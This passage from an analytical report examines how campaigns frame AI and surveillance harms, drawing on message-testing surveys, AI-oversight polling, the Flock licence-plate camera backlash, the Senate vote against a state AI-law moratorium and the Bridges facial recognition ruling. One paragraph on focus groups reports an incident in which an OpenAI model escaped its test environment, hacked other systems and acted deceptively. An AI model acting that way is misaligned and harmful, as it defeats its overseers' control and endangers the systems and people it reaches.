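Public concern about extinction might still be a poor basis for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages about existential risk with messages on five other themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study for the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three each on existential risk, children, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

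The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about ten times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. The forced choice stops people from rating everything highly, which is a common problem with ordinary scales.

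Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children, and existential risk had the lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and reached fourth place only among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored most consistently, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly judged sentence could lower a theme's average. Mental health did badly largely because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", while its other two messages scored about average.

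The safety frame covers dangers from the technology itself, including a chatbot that harms a child, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon and an uncontrolled system that kills everyone. People ranked one of these near the top and another at the bottom, so calling "safety" a popular or unpopular argument about AI means very little unless the danger is specified. The jobs theme, which ranked first, doesn't clearly fit the privacy, discrimination, collective-rights or safety frames, although a union could turn it into a demand for bargaining rights.

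Trippenbach and colleagues did not include privacy or discrimination as a theme. The closest theme, inequality, scored below average, but a message about the rich getting richer is quite different from one about a false match. The test is therefore no guide to the choice opponents of facial recognition faced.

The ranking also does not measure persuasion, since all 18 messages might have moved people towards regulation, or none of them. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did shift beliefs, so a message can rank last and still have an effect. Even a compelling message may not make people act. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to treat retraining as their own responsibility and seldom thought of politics.

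Trippenbach and colleagues write as advocates. They want the public to demand rules for AI, and they argue that anger about everyday harms could lead to testing, audits and liability laws that would also guard against catastrophe. The ranking supports the strategy they recommend, and an outside group might have written stronger extinction messages. They acknowledge some weaknesses. They suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own death and underestimate exponential growth. That explanation comes from research on other subjects, and they had no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

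### Better understanding, but which policies?

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments that dealt mainly with discrimination. The institute is an American non-profit that advises campaigners and charities on how to talk about social problems. It ran three waves of experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants spent at least 30 seconds on a short message before answering questions, while a control group went straight to the questions. The institute converted the answers into scores from 0 to 100.

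The methods supplement contains four graphs of results, each showing percentage change against the control group:

- **Garbage in, garbage out.** These messages explained that AI trained on biased data gives biased results. The two versions lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 3 percent, and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by between 2.75 and 7.24 percent. Two of the six changes were significant and two more were marginal.
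- **Human involvement.** Describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results lowered agreement that AI does not need humans, by 4.42 and 6.23 percent in the two versions.
- **Echo.** Comparing AI's output to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.75 percent. When the message also mentioned powerful people's control over AI, the increase was 6.50 percent.
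- **Amplification.** Saying that AI amplifies bias lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 3.99 percent and raised agreement that it causes harm by 3.57 percent, though the second change was only marginal.

These gains in understanding are modest, and some may be due to chance. The institute tested 32 messages against several sets of questions, and the graphs cover seven. It used the usual 5 percent significance threshold, with a looser 10 percent threshold for "marginal" effects, and describes no adjustment for the number of comparisons.

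None of the graphs shows a change in support for any policy, although testing that support was one of the stated purposes of the experiments. In the second and third waves, the researchers asked whether companies should have to check their products for bias every year, whether people should be able to sue over harm from AI, and whether companies should need permission to use personal data. The FrameWorks Institute's brief for campaigners describes people moving towards regulation, but its evidence for this comes from interviews and focus groups, which had no control group. If the institute had found a clear rise in policy support, it would have had good reason to publish it. The messages most likely changed what people knew about bias and did little to their views on regulation, but nobody outside the institute can be sure without the figures.

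The missing figures are unfortunate because the third wave came close to comparing privacy and discrimination directly. Even full results would not have separated the two frames cleanly, however, because the two messages about people losing control of their personal data also said that biased data harms Black, Brown and low-income communities.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either a text on how AI could save energy or a text on how much energy it consumes, and compared them with a control group. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points. It raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, less than a fifth as much. That increase is statistically significant only on a one-sided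 test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

The effect was much larger for one policy. The positive text, which described AI that makes buildings more efficient, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this was because the subsidy matched the subject of the text, while regulation of AI companies was a more general idea. The result gives some experimental support to the pattern in the facial recognition campaigns, where the complaint and the remedy often matched, and it suggests that a message raises support most for the policy that directly addresses it.

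### What changes when pollsters change the question

Large majorities of Americans already favour regulating AI, which leaves less room for a message to raise support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters (margin of error 4.2 points) that presented federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

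| Question | For oversight (%) | For the alternative, or opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69 | 19 |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68 | 20 |
| Required or voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62 | 24 |
| Support or oppose safety testing before release | 71 | 13 |
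| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65 | 19 |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59 | 23 |

The institute presents the range as proof that support survives changes in framing, and no wording came close to reversing the majority. But the eight questions also differ in the policies and alternatives they offer. Testing for national security is narrower than mandatory standards, and company-led standards are a more attractive alternative than no regulation. So the 19-point range reflects differences in both wording and substance, and the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

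Party differences suggest that the wording affected support. Safety testing before release had the support of 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans. National-security testing had the support of 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. A security argument may help a campaigner who needs Republican votes, but lose some Democratic support.

The largest change in support came from changing the alternative to a ban. When voters had to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, including safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent. Similarly, for AI systems more powerful than today's, voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred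 mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A campaign can truthfully report majority support for a ban if its poll leaves out the option of regulation.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposals for governing AI whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. The proposals put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

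Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. The gap appeared in all seven countries, though it was not significant in China, and was about the same for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices. The experiment measures what people want from a rule, and the word "safety" covers far more than the danger of an uncontrolled system. In policing, for example, some people may have taken it to mean protection from crime.

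### Focus groups after the Hugging Face incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a speech, so researchers can see which lines they like.

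In July the speech relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August groups met, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. It became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer struck them as scaremongering.

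That change is plausible, but Engagious did not measure it. Engagious does not give the number of participants, and it compared separate rounds of groups without assigning people at random. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The account of the incident also gave the groups new information, so their reaction was closer to learning a fact than to a pure framing effect.

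People in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more open to specific measures. A campaign may be able to win support for a frontier safety rule without first persuading anyone that AI could end the world.

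The FrameWorks Institute had given campaigners nearly the opposite advice about such fears, suggesting that they tell people AI is not conscious. In its focus groups, this calmed talk of a machine takeover and left room to discuss bias. FrameWorks wanted attention on discrimination, while Engagious wanted a message that would build support for safety guardrails. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that FrameWorks may have worried more than necessary, since reading about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms.

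### From opinion to law

A shift in opinion must last to influence a legislature, and the evidence on whether such shifts last is discouraging. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. The differences between the groups had disappeared, both on whether politicians should intervene and on every specific policy. A single speech is a weak treatment, and the American election and the collapse of the German government came between the two surveys. Real campaigns repeat their messages, so their effects may last longer, but none of the AI experiments described here tested a message repeated over months.

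People also do much less than they say they will. In the three-country experiment, nearly 43 percent of participants said they would sign one of three petitions about AI and automation, but about 3 percent did. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. The pessimistic speech, which had raised demand for political intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

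AI also ranks low among voters' priorities. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public is not paying attention, officials, lobbyists and institutions largely decide what becomes law. If so, a few more percentage points of support for regulation matter less than whether voters would punish a politician for ignoring the issue. Federal politicians have kept proposing to bar states from regulating AI, although the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters want that.

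The ranking of themes in a message test does not reliably predict the order in which laws pass. California enacted one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from frontier models in the autumn of 2025, weeks before the Seismic Foundation's participants ranked children near the top and extinction at the bottom. None of these studies questioned legislators or judges, who may respond to arguments that do not persuade the public.

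Opinion research is more informative about the kind of rule people will accept. Voters in several surveys preferred specific safeguards to either banning AI or leaving companies unregulated, and their support rose most for policies that directly addressed the problem they had just read about. These findings should matter most where residents vote on a measure themselves. For example, the result of a local referendum on a data centre could depend on whether the ballot includes an option to allow it with safeguards, as well as options to ban it or let it open without rules.

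## Who joins: coalitions against licence plate cameras and against a ban on state AI laws

Most safeguards pass through a council or legislature, whose members notice which organisations have turned up and whether any belong to their own side. A frame affects who turns up because it identifies the people being harmed. A trade union may leave street cameras to lawyers if campaigners describe them as a data protection problem, but it has a reason to come if they describe them as a way to find out who attended a picket line. A frame can also drive allies away, as when conservatives who dislike being tracked avoid a campaign mainly about racist policing.

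### Why activists left surveillance to the experts

In June 2013 the press began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting communications data in bulk. British digital rights groups formed a coalition called Don't Spy On Us. They lobbied Parliament, took the government to court and promoted encryption. In *Towards data justice?* (2016), Dencik, Hintz and Cable asked whether other activists had joined them. Between March and June 2015 they interviewed 11 people from organisations that included Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Muslim Council of Wales and a housing group.

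These activists knew a lot about surveillance, since many had been in groups that undercover police infiltrated or knew somebody who had. Few were surprised by the leaks, and only Greenpeace overhauled its communications as a direct result. Most sympathised with the privacy campaigners but saw surveillance as a specialist issue. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," an anti-fracking activist said. Some associated encryption with groups that had something to hide, whereas they saw themselves as open, lawful mass movements. Several also relied on Facebook, or on software that gathered supporters' social media profiles, so campaigning against data collection would have been awkward.

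Dencik and colleagues blame the "techno-legal" terms of the debate, in which the remedies were better software and better privacy law. They propose talking about "data justice" instead, to connect data collection to disputes over work, welfare, discrimination and the environment. Their explanation is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but interviews with 11 people, drawn mostly from the researchers' existing contacts, cannot establish it. Nobody tested whether the activists would have joined if the issue had been described differently. Other factors could also explain why they didn't, since they had limited time and money and the leaks had mostly confirmed what they already believed.

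### Plate cameras and immigration

A later American campaign, against licence plate cameras, did attract groups with other causes. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras that photograph the back of each passing car. Its software reads the licence plate and records the make, model and colour, and police can search these records both locally and across a national network. By early 2026 more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies had contracts with Flock. The company says it has 120,000 cameras, but a security researcher has mapped more than 170,000.

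Civil liberties groups had objected to plate readers for years while cities kept buying them. In 2025 the complaints became more specific. The news site 404 Media reported that Texas sheriff's deputies had used plate readers to search for the car of a woman who had an abortion. Flock, which makes the cameras, admitted to a pilot programme with US Customs and Border Protection after its chief executive had denied having federal contracts. Search logs showed that local officers had entered "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, as their reason for looking up a car. These reports gave people who cared about abortion or deportation their own reasons to attend council meetings about the cameras.

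Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) listed four liberal college towns among the cities that had dropped Flock: Flagstaff in Arizona, Cambridge in Massachusetts, Eugene in Oregon and Santa Cruz in California. Santa Cruz councillor Susie O'Hara was already worried about Flock's conduct when an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. O'Hara called the killing a turning point. Six days after the killing, the council voted to end its contract with Flock.

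Even in this period, some local governments rejected the cameras for reasons other than immigration. EFF (2025) reported that Hays County and the city of San Marcos, both in Texas, did so after asking for evidence that the cameras worked and getting none.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, countered the campaign's framing by writing to customers that the company and the police were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "defund the police". Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that local citizens were asking legitimate questions and that this was "democracy in action". A few days later, Staunton published the exchange and announced that it was ending its contract with Flock.

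### How Republicans came in

Reports of police misuse gave the campaign an argument that didn't depend on anybody's view of immigration or abortion. In August 2026 the *Washington Post* found that more than 50 officers had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers. Some had used them to track former partners.

On 26 August Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, switched off its licence plate cameras. Three hours later Cave Creek, a small Republican-leaning town nearby, ended its contract too. Gioino (2026) reported their reasons in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. Tempe's mayor said the risk of misuse was too great, although monthly audits had found none and he acknowledged that the cameras helped police. Cave Creek officials objected mainly to the network, because they saw no way to guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies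 could search the town's records. Liberal cities had made the same objection, but their concern was searches by federal immigration agents.

The same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Flock, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, promised a bill against it. Two Republican governors acted within days. According to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026), Greg Abbott of Texas blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras on 28 August, and Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways on 31 August. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had said that a drive to a roadside shop was "none of the government's damn business".

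The left and right agreed more on opposing licence plate cameras than on their reasons for doing so. Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) quotes *Vox* writer Caitlin Dewey's observation that critics on the right attack government overreach, while those on the left link the cameras to corporate surveillance, racist policing, abortion and immigration enforcement. The privacy frame was broad enough to include both groups. Hawley talked about the Bill of Rights, while Sanders talked about AI "oligarchs" who profit by helping the government track people.

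The coalition against licence plate cameras lost part of its original focus as it widened. Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison introduced the Flock-Off Act, which would cut off federal money for plate readers. Its co-sponsors included Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and four more Republicans. The bill makes an exception for the border, although the first wave of cancellations had largely been about immigration enforcement.

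Public opinion also turned against plate readers. In late August 2026, 38 percent of Americans supported police use of them and 46 percent opposed it. A YouGov poll a year earlier had found 45 percent in support and 33 percent opposed. The later poll was taken during the scandals, so it reflects their effect as well as that of anything campaigners said.

### How many places left

Published totals of decisions against Flock's licence plate cameras range from about 23 to 214, largely because they count different things. Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) counts only votes by city councils, so its figure is for councils, although the headline says states. The activist site DeFlock also counts places that rejected the cameras. The broadest list is the *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by the California non-profit Secure Justice. It covers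 cities, counties, sheriffs and other institutions, and includes both suspensions and terminations. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the tracker's totals, and Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, gives the ACLU's.

| Source of the count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | February to December 2025 | At least 23 |
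| Michigan Public | January 2025 to February 2026 | At least 30 |
| ACLU | Year to July 2026 | More than 55 |
| Washington Examiner | From January 2026 | About 23 |
| DeFlock | January 2025 to 26 August 2026 | More than 90 |
| Secure Justice | August 2026 alone | 90 |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 |

Two of these figures are about 90, but DeFlock's covers 20 months and Secure Justice's covers one. Different definitions explain some of the gap, and DeFlock's total also stops before the last days of August, when Texas and Florida acted. All the long-running counts show that departures sped up during 2026. Even 214 is small compared with the more than 5,000 agencies with contracts, and Flock said early in the year that new customers far outnumbered those leaving.

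Cities continued to drop licence plate cameras into the autumn. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) notes that voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras in November. San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut its cameras off, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Oshkosh, Wisconsin, banned plate readers of any make. But Charlotte, North Carolina, was considering more Flock cameras, and the council in Greer, South Carolina, voted 5 to 3 to delay a ban, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026).

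On 2 December Flock announced it was cutting 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the company did not specifically blame the misuse scandals. Flock also promised a new product to prevent misuse but did not explain how it would work.

### Matching the remedy to the complaint

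Within this one campaign, different complaints about the same cameras led to different remedies.

| Complaint | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officers search for private reasons | Case codes, audits of search logs, written approval | Flock's changes in 2026; Hawley's bill |
| Federal agencies search local records | Limits on sharing | Flagstaff, late 2025 |
| The vendor controls the data | New contract terms or a new vendor | Los Angeles; Fitchburg, Wisconsin |
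| The network records everybody's movements | Removal | Tempe |

The narrower remedies often failed to satisfy people. Flagstaff's police took the city's records out of Flock's national and statewide networks, shared them with only two local agencies and halved the storage period to 14 days. Residents kept objecting, and the council ended the contract. When Flock made officers choose an offence from a menu before searching, O'Hara pointed out that someone looking for an immigrant could choose a more acceptable offence.

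In Mountain View, California, the police chief had designed the programme to keep out federal and out-of-state agencies, but an audit found that the system had not enforced the rule. Each of these remedies relied on the company or the police to restrain themselves, and people had stopped trusting them to do it. Removing the cameras requires much less trust, which helps explain why Tempe took its cameras down even though its audits were clean.

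Negotiation could work where officials still trusted Flock. Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, twice delayed renewing its contract over security and privacy, then signed after obtaining extra safeguards. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) quotes its mayor as saying that shoplifting had closed shops and eliminated hundreds of jobs. Flock similarly defends its cameras by crediting them with helping to close about a million investigations and locate some 10,000 missing people in a year.

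False alerts had no obvious remedy of their own. An inspector general in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. In Florida, police jailed Lindsey Isaacs for 13 days because her car was the same model as one officers were looking for. Similar errors in facial recognition led to accuracy tests. The Los Angeles police instead announced that they would not renew their contract with Flock, citing ownership of the data, though they were still negotiating with the company in September.

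### When the company is the complaint

If people see Flock itself as the problem, replacing it looks like a solution. Fitchburg's council gave its police 120 days to find a vendor that offered more control over access to data, and the mayor stressed that the city was not against the technology. Some other police departments have also switched from Flock to a competitor.

Denver did the same. EFF listed it among the places that had ended Flock programmes in 2025, but at that point the mayor had extended the contract after the council unanimously rejected it. breached.company (2026), a security blog, reports that the city dropped Flock in March 2026 and gave the work to Axon, which also makes tasers and police body cameras. The new contract covers 50 cameras instead of 100, allows records to be kept for 21 days instead of 30, requires every search to be logged and includes no national database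 run by the vendor. These terms address the complaint about federal access fairly well, but they do much less about mass surveillance, because the cameras still photograph every passing car and Axon already holds other kinds of police records.

The bills in Congress named after Flock would also apply to its competitors. Smalley (2026) compares the two main bills in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (ALPRs are automated licence plate readers). Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would leave the cameras up but require routine audits, encryption, deletion of data after 10 days and written approval before searches. It would also prohibit selling the data and adding facial recognition. The bill from Sanders, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop federal agencies from using plate readers, withhold federal money from states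 that deploy them and let people sue the federal government over violations of their rights. An ACLU lawyer welcomed both bills but said that only a ban would keep people safe.

Party does not reliably predict how far the other proposals go. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) describes a bill by Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, that would ban federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people by plate, face or other biometric data. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would withhold some transport money from states that allow plate readers, with exceptions for tolls, stolen cars and missing people. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has drafted a model law that would usually require officials to get a warrant to see where a car has been.

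A coalition that agrees only on what it opposes can split over these choices. Removing a camera from a town is simple enough for both wings to vote for, but a national law has to settle whether police may keep plate readers at all, and Hawley and the ACLU disagree on that. As of early October, it was still unclear whether Congress would vote on any of the bills that year.

### Did the scandals do the work?

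Framing may have had little to do with the collapse in support. The privacy argument against plate readers was already years old when a change of government in Washington made liberal cities afraid of sharing data, and a run of criminal cases against police officers followed. The timing fits this account. Michigan Public found that much of the early activity came in the three months to February 2026, as federal immigration enforcement escalated. The jump in August came in the same month as the *Washington Post* investigation. Abbott's order came on the eve of a *Texas Tribune* report that a state agency had quietly spent $30 million from a tax on car insurance on Flock cameras. Tempe and Cave Creek acted within hours of each other, which suggests that both were responding to national news.

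The change of government explains the first wave better than the second, because it gave Democrats a reason to distrust federal access, but Hawley, Abbott and DeSantis belong to the president's party. Republicans more likely joined because of misuse scandals, which Reason also says contributed to the shift in public opinion.

The same scandal can be framed to support different conclusions. Flock treats an officer who stalks a former partner as a rule-breaker whom better logs would catch, while its opponents treat him as proof that no such network can be safe. Officials responded differently to reports of similar abuse. Atlanta's mayor ordered a 30-day review, Tempe removed its cameras, and Charlotte considered buying more after police arrested an officer for misuse. These cities also differ in crime, politics and contract dates, so comparing them cannot establish how much the framing contributed.

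Flock's contracts come up for renewal, so opponents regularly get a vote they can win without passing a law. EFF attributes its successes in 2025 mainly to councillors treating renewal as a political decision, with refusal as an option. Some places left Flock for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. Guadalupe County, Texas, cited the cost of the cameras and vandalism, and its sheriff still supported the technology.

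The wave probably would not have happened without the scandals and the federal crackdown, and the framing probably influenced who acted on them and what they asked for. Cave Creek would have had little reason to join a campaign that described plate cameras only as a tool of deportation.

### Ninety-nine to one

The coalition against plate cameras formed around an object people could see at the roadside, but an equally broad one had formed a year earlier around a clause in a budget bill. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including large technology companies and investors, argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American firms in their competition with China. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption, and this version was unusually sweeping because Congress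 had no comparable national rules to replace the state ones.

Each group that opposed the ban on state AI laws had, or hoped for, a state law that the ban would have blocked, so the groups did not need to agree on what was wrong with AI.

| Who objected | Main argument | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | States' rights | Their power to legislate |
| State attorneys general of both parties | Fraud and deepfakes | Consumer protection laws |
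| Senator Marsha Blackburn and musicians | Theft of voices | Tennessee's 2024 law against voice cloning |
| Children's groups | Safety | Rules on chatbots and social media |
| Civil rights groups | Discrimination | Laws on automated hiring and lending |
| Unions | Jobs and working conditions | Limits on workplace monitoring |
| Some AI safety advocates | Catastrophic risk | Transparency rules for frontier models |

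Senators who supported the moratorium tried to break up this coalition by exempting its most popular causes. Ted Cruz of Texas had already rewritten the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, to comply with the Senate's rules for budget bills. He then agreed with Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Children's groups and others argued that this would let companies challenge the laws the deal was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

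The vote count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to defend a provision that was going to lose in an overnight session on a tax bill. The vote also doesn't show that arguments about AI harm were decisive. Governors and attorneys general have an interest in their own powers whatever the subject, and Republicans could oppose the ban on states' rights grounds without having an opinion on AI. But arguments about particular harms do seem to have changed the deal. Blackburn's objections were about children and performers, and the compromise failed over whether its exemptions for them would work.

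Scandal and changes in public opinion explain this vote less well than they explain the plate camera cancellations. The change of government mattered in a different way, because the proposal came from a Republican Congress. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. The opponents only had to agree that states should stay free to regulate AI, and they would have split at once over which state laws were good.

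After the vote, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill late in 2025. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order also called for a draft federal law to override state rules, but said the draft should leave state child safety laws alone. Cruz had offered the same exemption in the summer, and both times the aim was to get the coalition's most popular members to drop their opposition.

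An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in 2026 federal politicians were still proposing a ban on state AI laws. Meanwhile, states kept passing laws. Maryland, for example, banned larger grocery shops from surveillance pricing, which means using data about customers to set what they pay. In Congress, the plate camera bills by Sanders and Krishnamoorthi would also use federal money to influence states, as Cruz's clause would, but to make them restrict a technology instead of leaving it alone.

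## Court challenges to state surveillance: privacy and equality claims compared

People who cannot persuade a council to take down its cameras can sometimes sue, but they must fit their complaint into a claim the law already recognises. Judges decide whether a public body broke a particular rule, not whether surveillance is a good idea, and what they order depends largely on that rule.

### From grievance to claim

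Courts usually require claimants to show that the surveillance directly affected them, which is hard when a system scans everyone and deletes most of what it collects. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over live facial recognition without being able to prove that the cameras had scanned him. The force couldn't check, and accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons". Dutch law is less restrictive and lets organisations sue on behalf of the public.

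Privacy and equality claims also differ in what the claimant must prove. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Once a claimant shows that the state has interfered with private life, the state must show that it acted "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules clear enough to limit officials' discretion, and that the interference was proportionate to its purpose.

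British public bodies have a separate equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies might discriminate. A claimant can win by showing that an authority failed to consider this properly, even if nobody has suffered discrimination. Under the US constitution, a claim of racial discrimination requires proof that officials intended it, and software error rates seldom prove intent. Someone wrongly arrested in the US has a simpler argument under the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the person committed a crime.

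A court that upholds a claim may award damages, declare that an authority acted unlawfully, set aside a law or order officials to stop. Judges tend to grant only what is needed to remedy the breach, so police who lacked clear rules can write them and resume the surveillance.

### Bridges: five arguments about the same cameras

Bridges said he was a few feet from a camera van in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, and near another in March 2018 while protesting outside a defence exhibition. No officer spoke to him on either occasion. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal upheld three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

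| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result | What the police then had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private life: legal basis | No clear rules said whom the police could look for, or where | Won | Set limits on watchlists and locations |
| Private life: proportionality | The lower court should have counted the effect on everyone scanned | Lost | Nothing |
| Data protection: impact assessment | The force had misjudged the risks to people's rights | Won | Assess the risks again |
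| Data protection: policy document | The lower court should have ruled the force's document on sensitive data inadequate | Lost | Nothing, though the force had already revised it |
| Equality duty | The force had never properly checked for racial or sexual bias | Won | Take reasonable steps to find out |

On the legal basis, the judges found that officers had too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One police document allowed the force to include "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another said only that the force had used the cameras in settings ranging from concerts to indoor arenas.

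Bridges won his challenge to the impact assessment, a written examination of a system's likely harms. The force had based it on the view that the cameras complied with Article 8, so it was deficient once the judges decided they did not. A lawyer for the data protection regulator also complained that the assessment ignored racial and gender bias, but the judges declined to consider that complaint under this ground because Bridges had not included it when he set out his appeal.

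The proportionality argument came closest to what opponents of mass surveillance object to. South Wales Police had scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments, and nearly all belonged to people of no interest to them. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, said that the court should weigh the benefits of the cameras against their effect on everyone who had walked past at the two events. The judges replied that Bridges had complained about the use of the technology against himself, and that its effect on him was negligible. They said the effect did not become weightier because other people had experienced it too, as this was "not a question of simple multiplication".

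Because the case was about only one of the half a million people affected, the judges gave little weight to the small intrusion on the rest. But they suggested that a court might count everyone affected if somebody challenged a general policy.

### Winning on equality without proving bias

Bridges complained that the police force had never made sure its software was unbiased. He did not allege that it was biased, and the judges saw no clear evidence that it was. The lower court had found "an air of unreality" about his argument, but the appeal judges said it raised a serious issue of public concern. They traced the equality duty to the inquiry into the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The inquiry's 1999 report found institutional racism.

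One of the force's three answers was that an officer checked every match before anybody acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes in identifying strangers. Another was that an officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias, since about 98 percent of both the correct and the false alerts involved white people. The judges said this meant little without knowing the race and sex of everyone who had passed without setting off an alert, which nobody could know because the system deleted those people's data to protect their privacy.

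The third answer was an assurance from the supplier that it had trained the software on a wide mix of faces. The supplier would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges found the refusal understandable but said that the police could not meet their own duty by relying on the assurance. This affects anyone who sells such systems, because a police force that cannot get the information from the supplier has to commission a test.

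### What the police did next

The judges granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. Bridges had originally sought damages as well, but both sides eventually agreed that a declaration was enough. They disagreed about its wording, and the court preferred the police's version. Liberty, which had supported Bridges, called for a ban. The chief constable, Matt Jukes, said the ruling was "a judgment that we can work with", according to Professional Security, and the force did not appeal.

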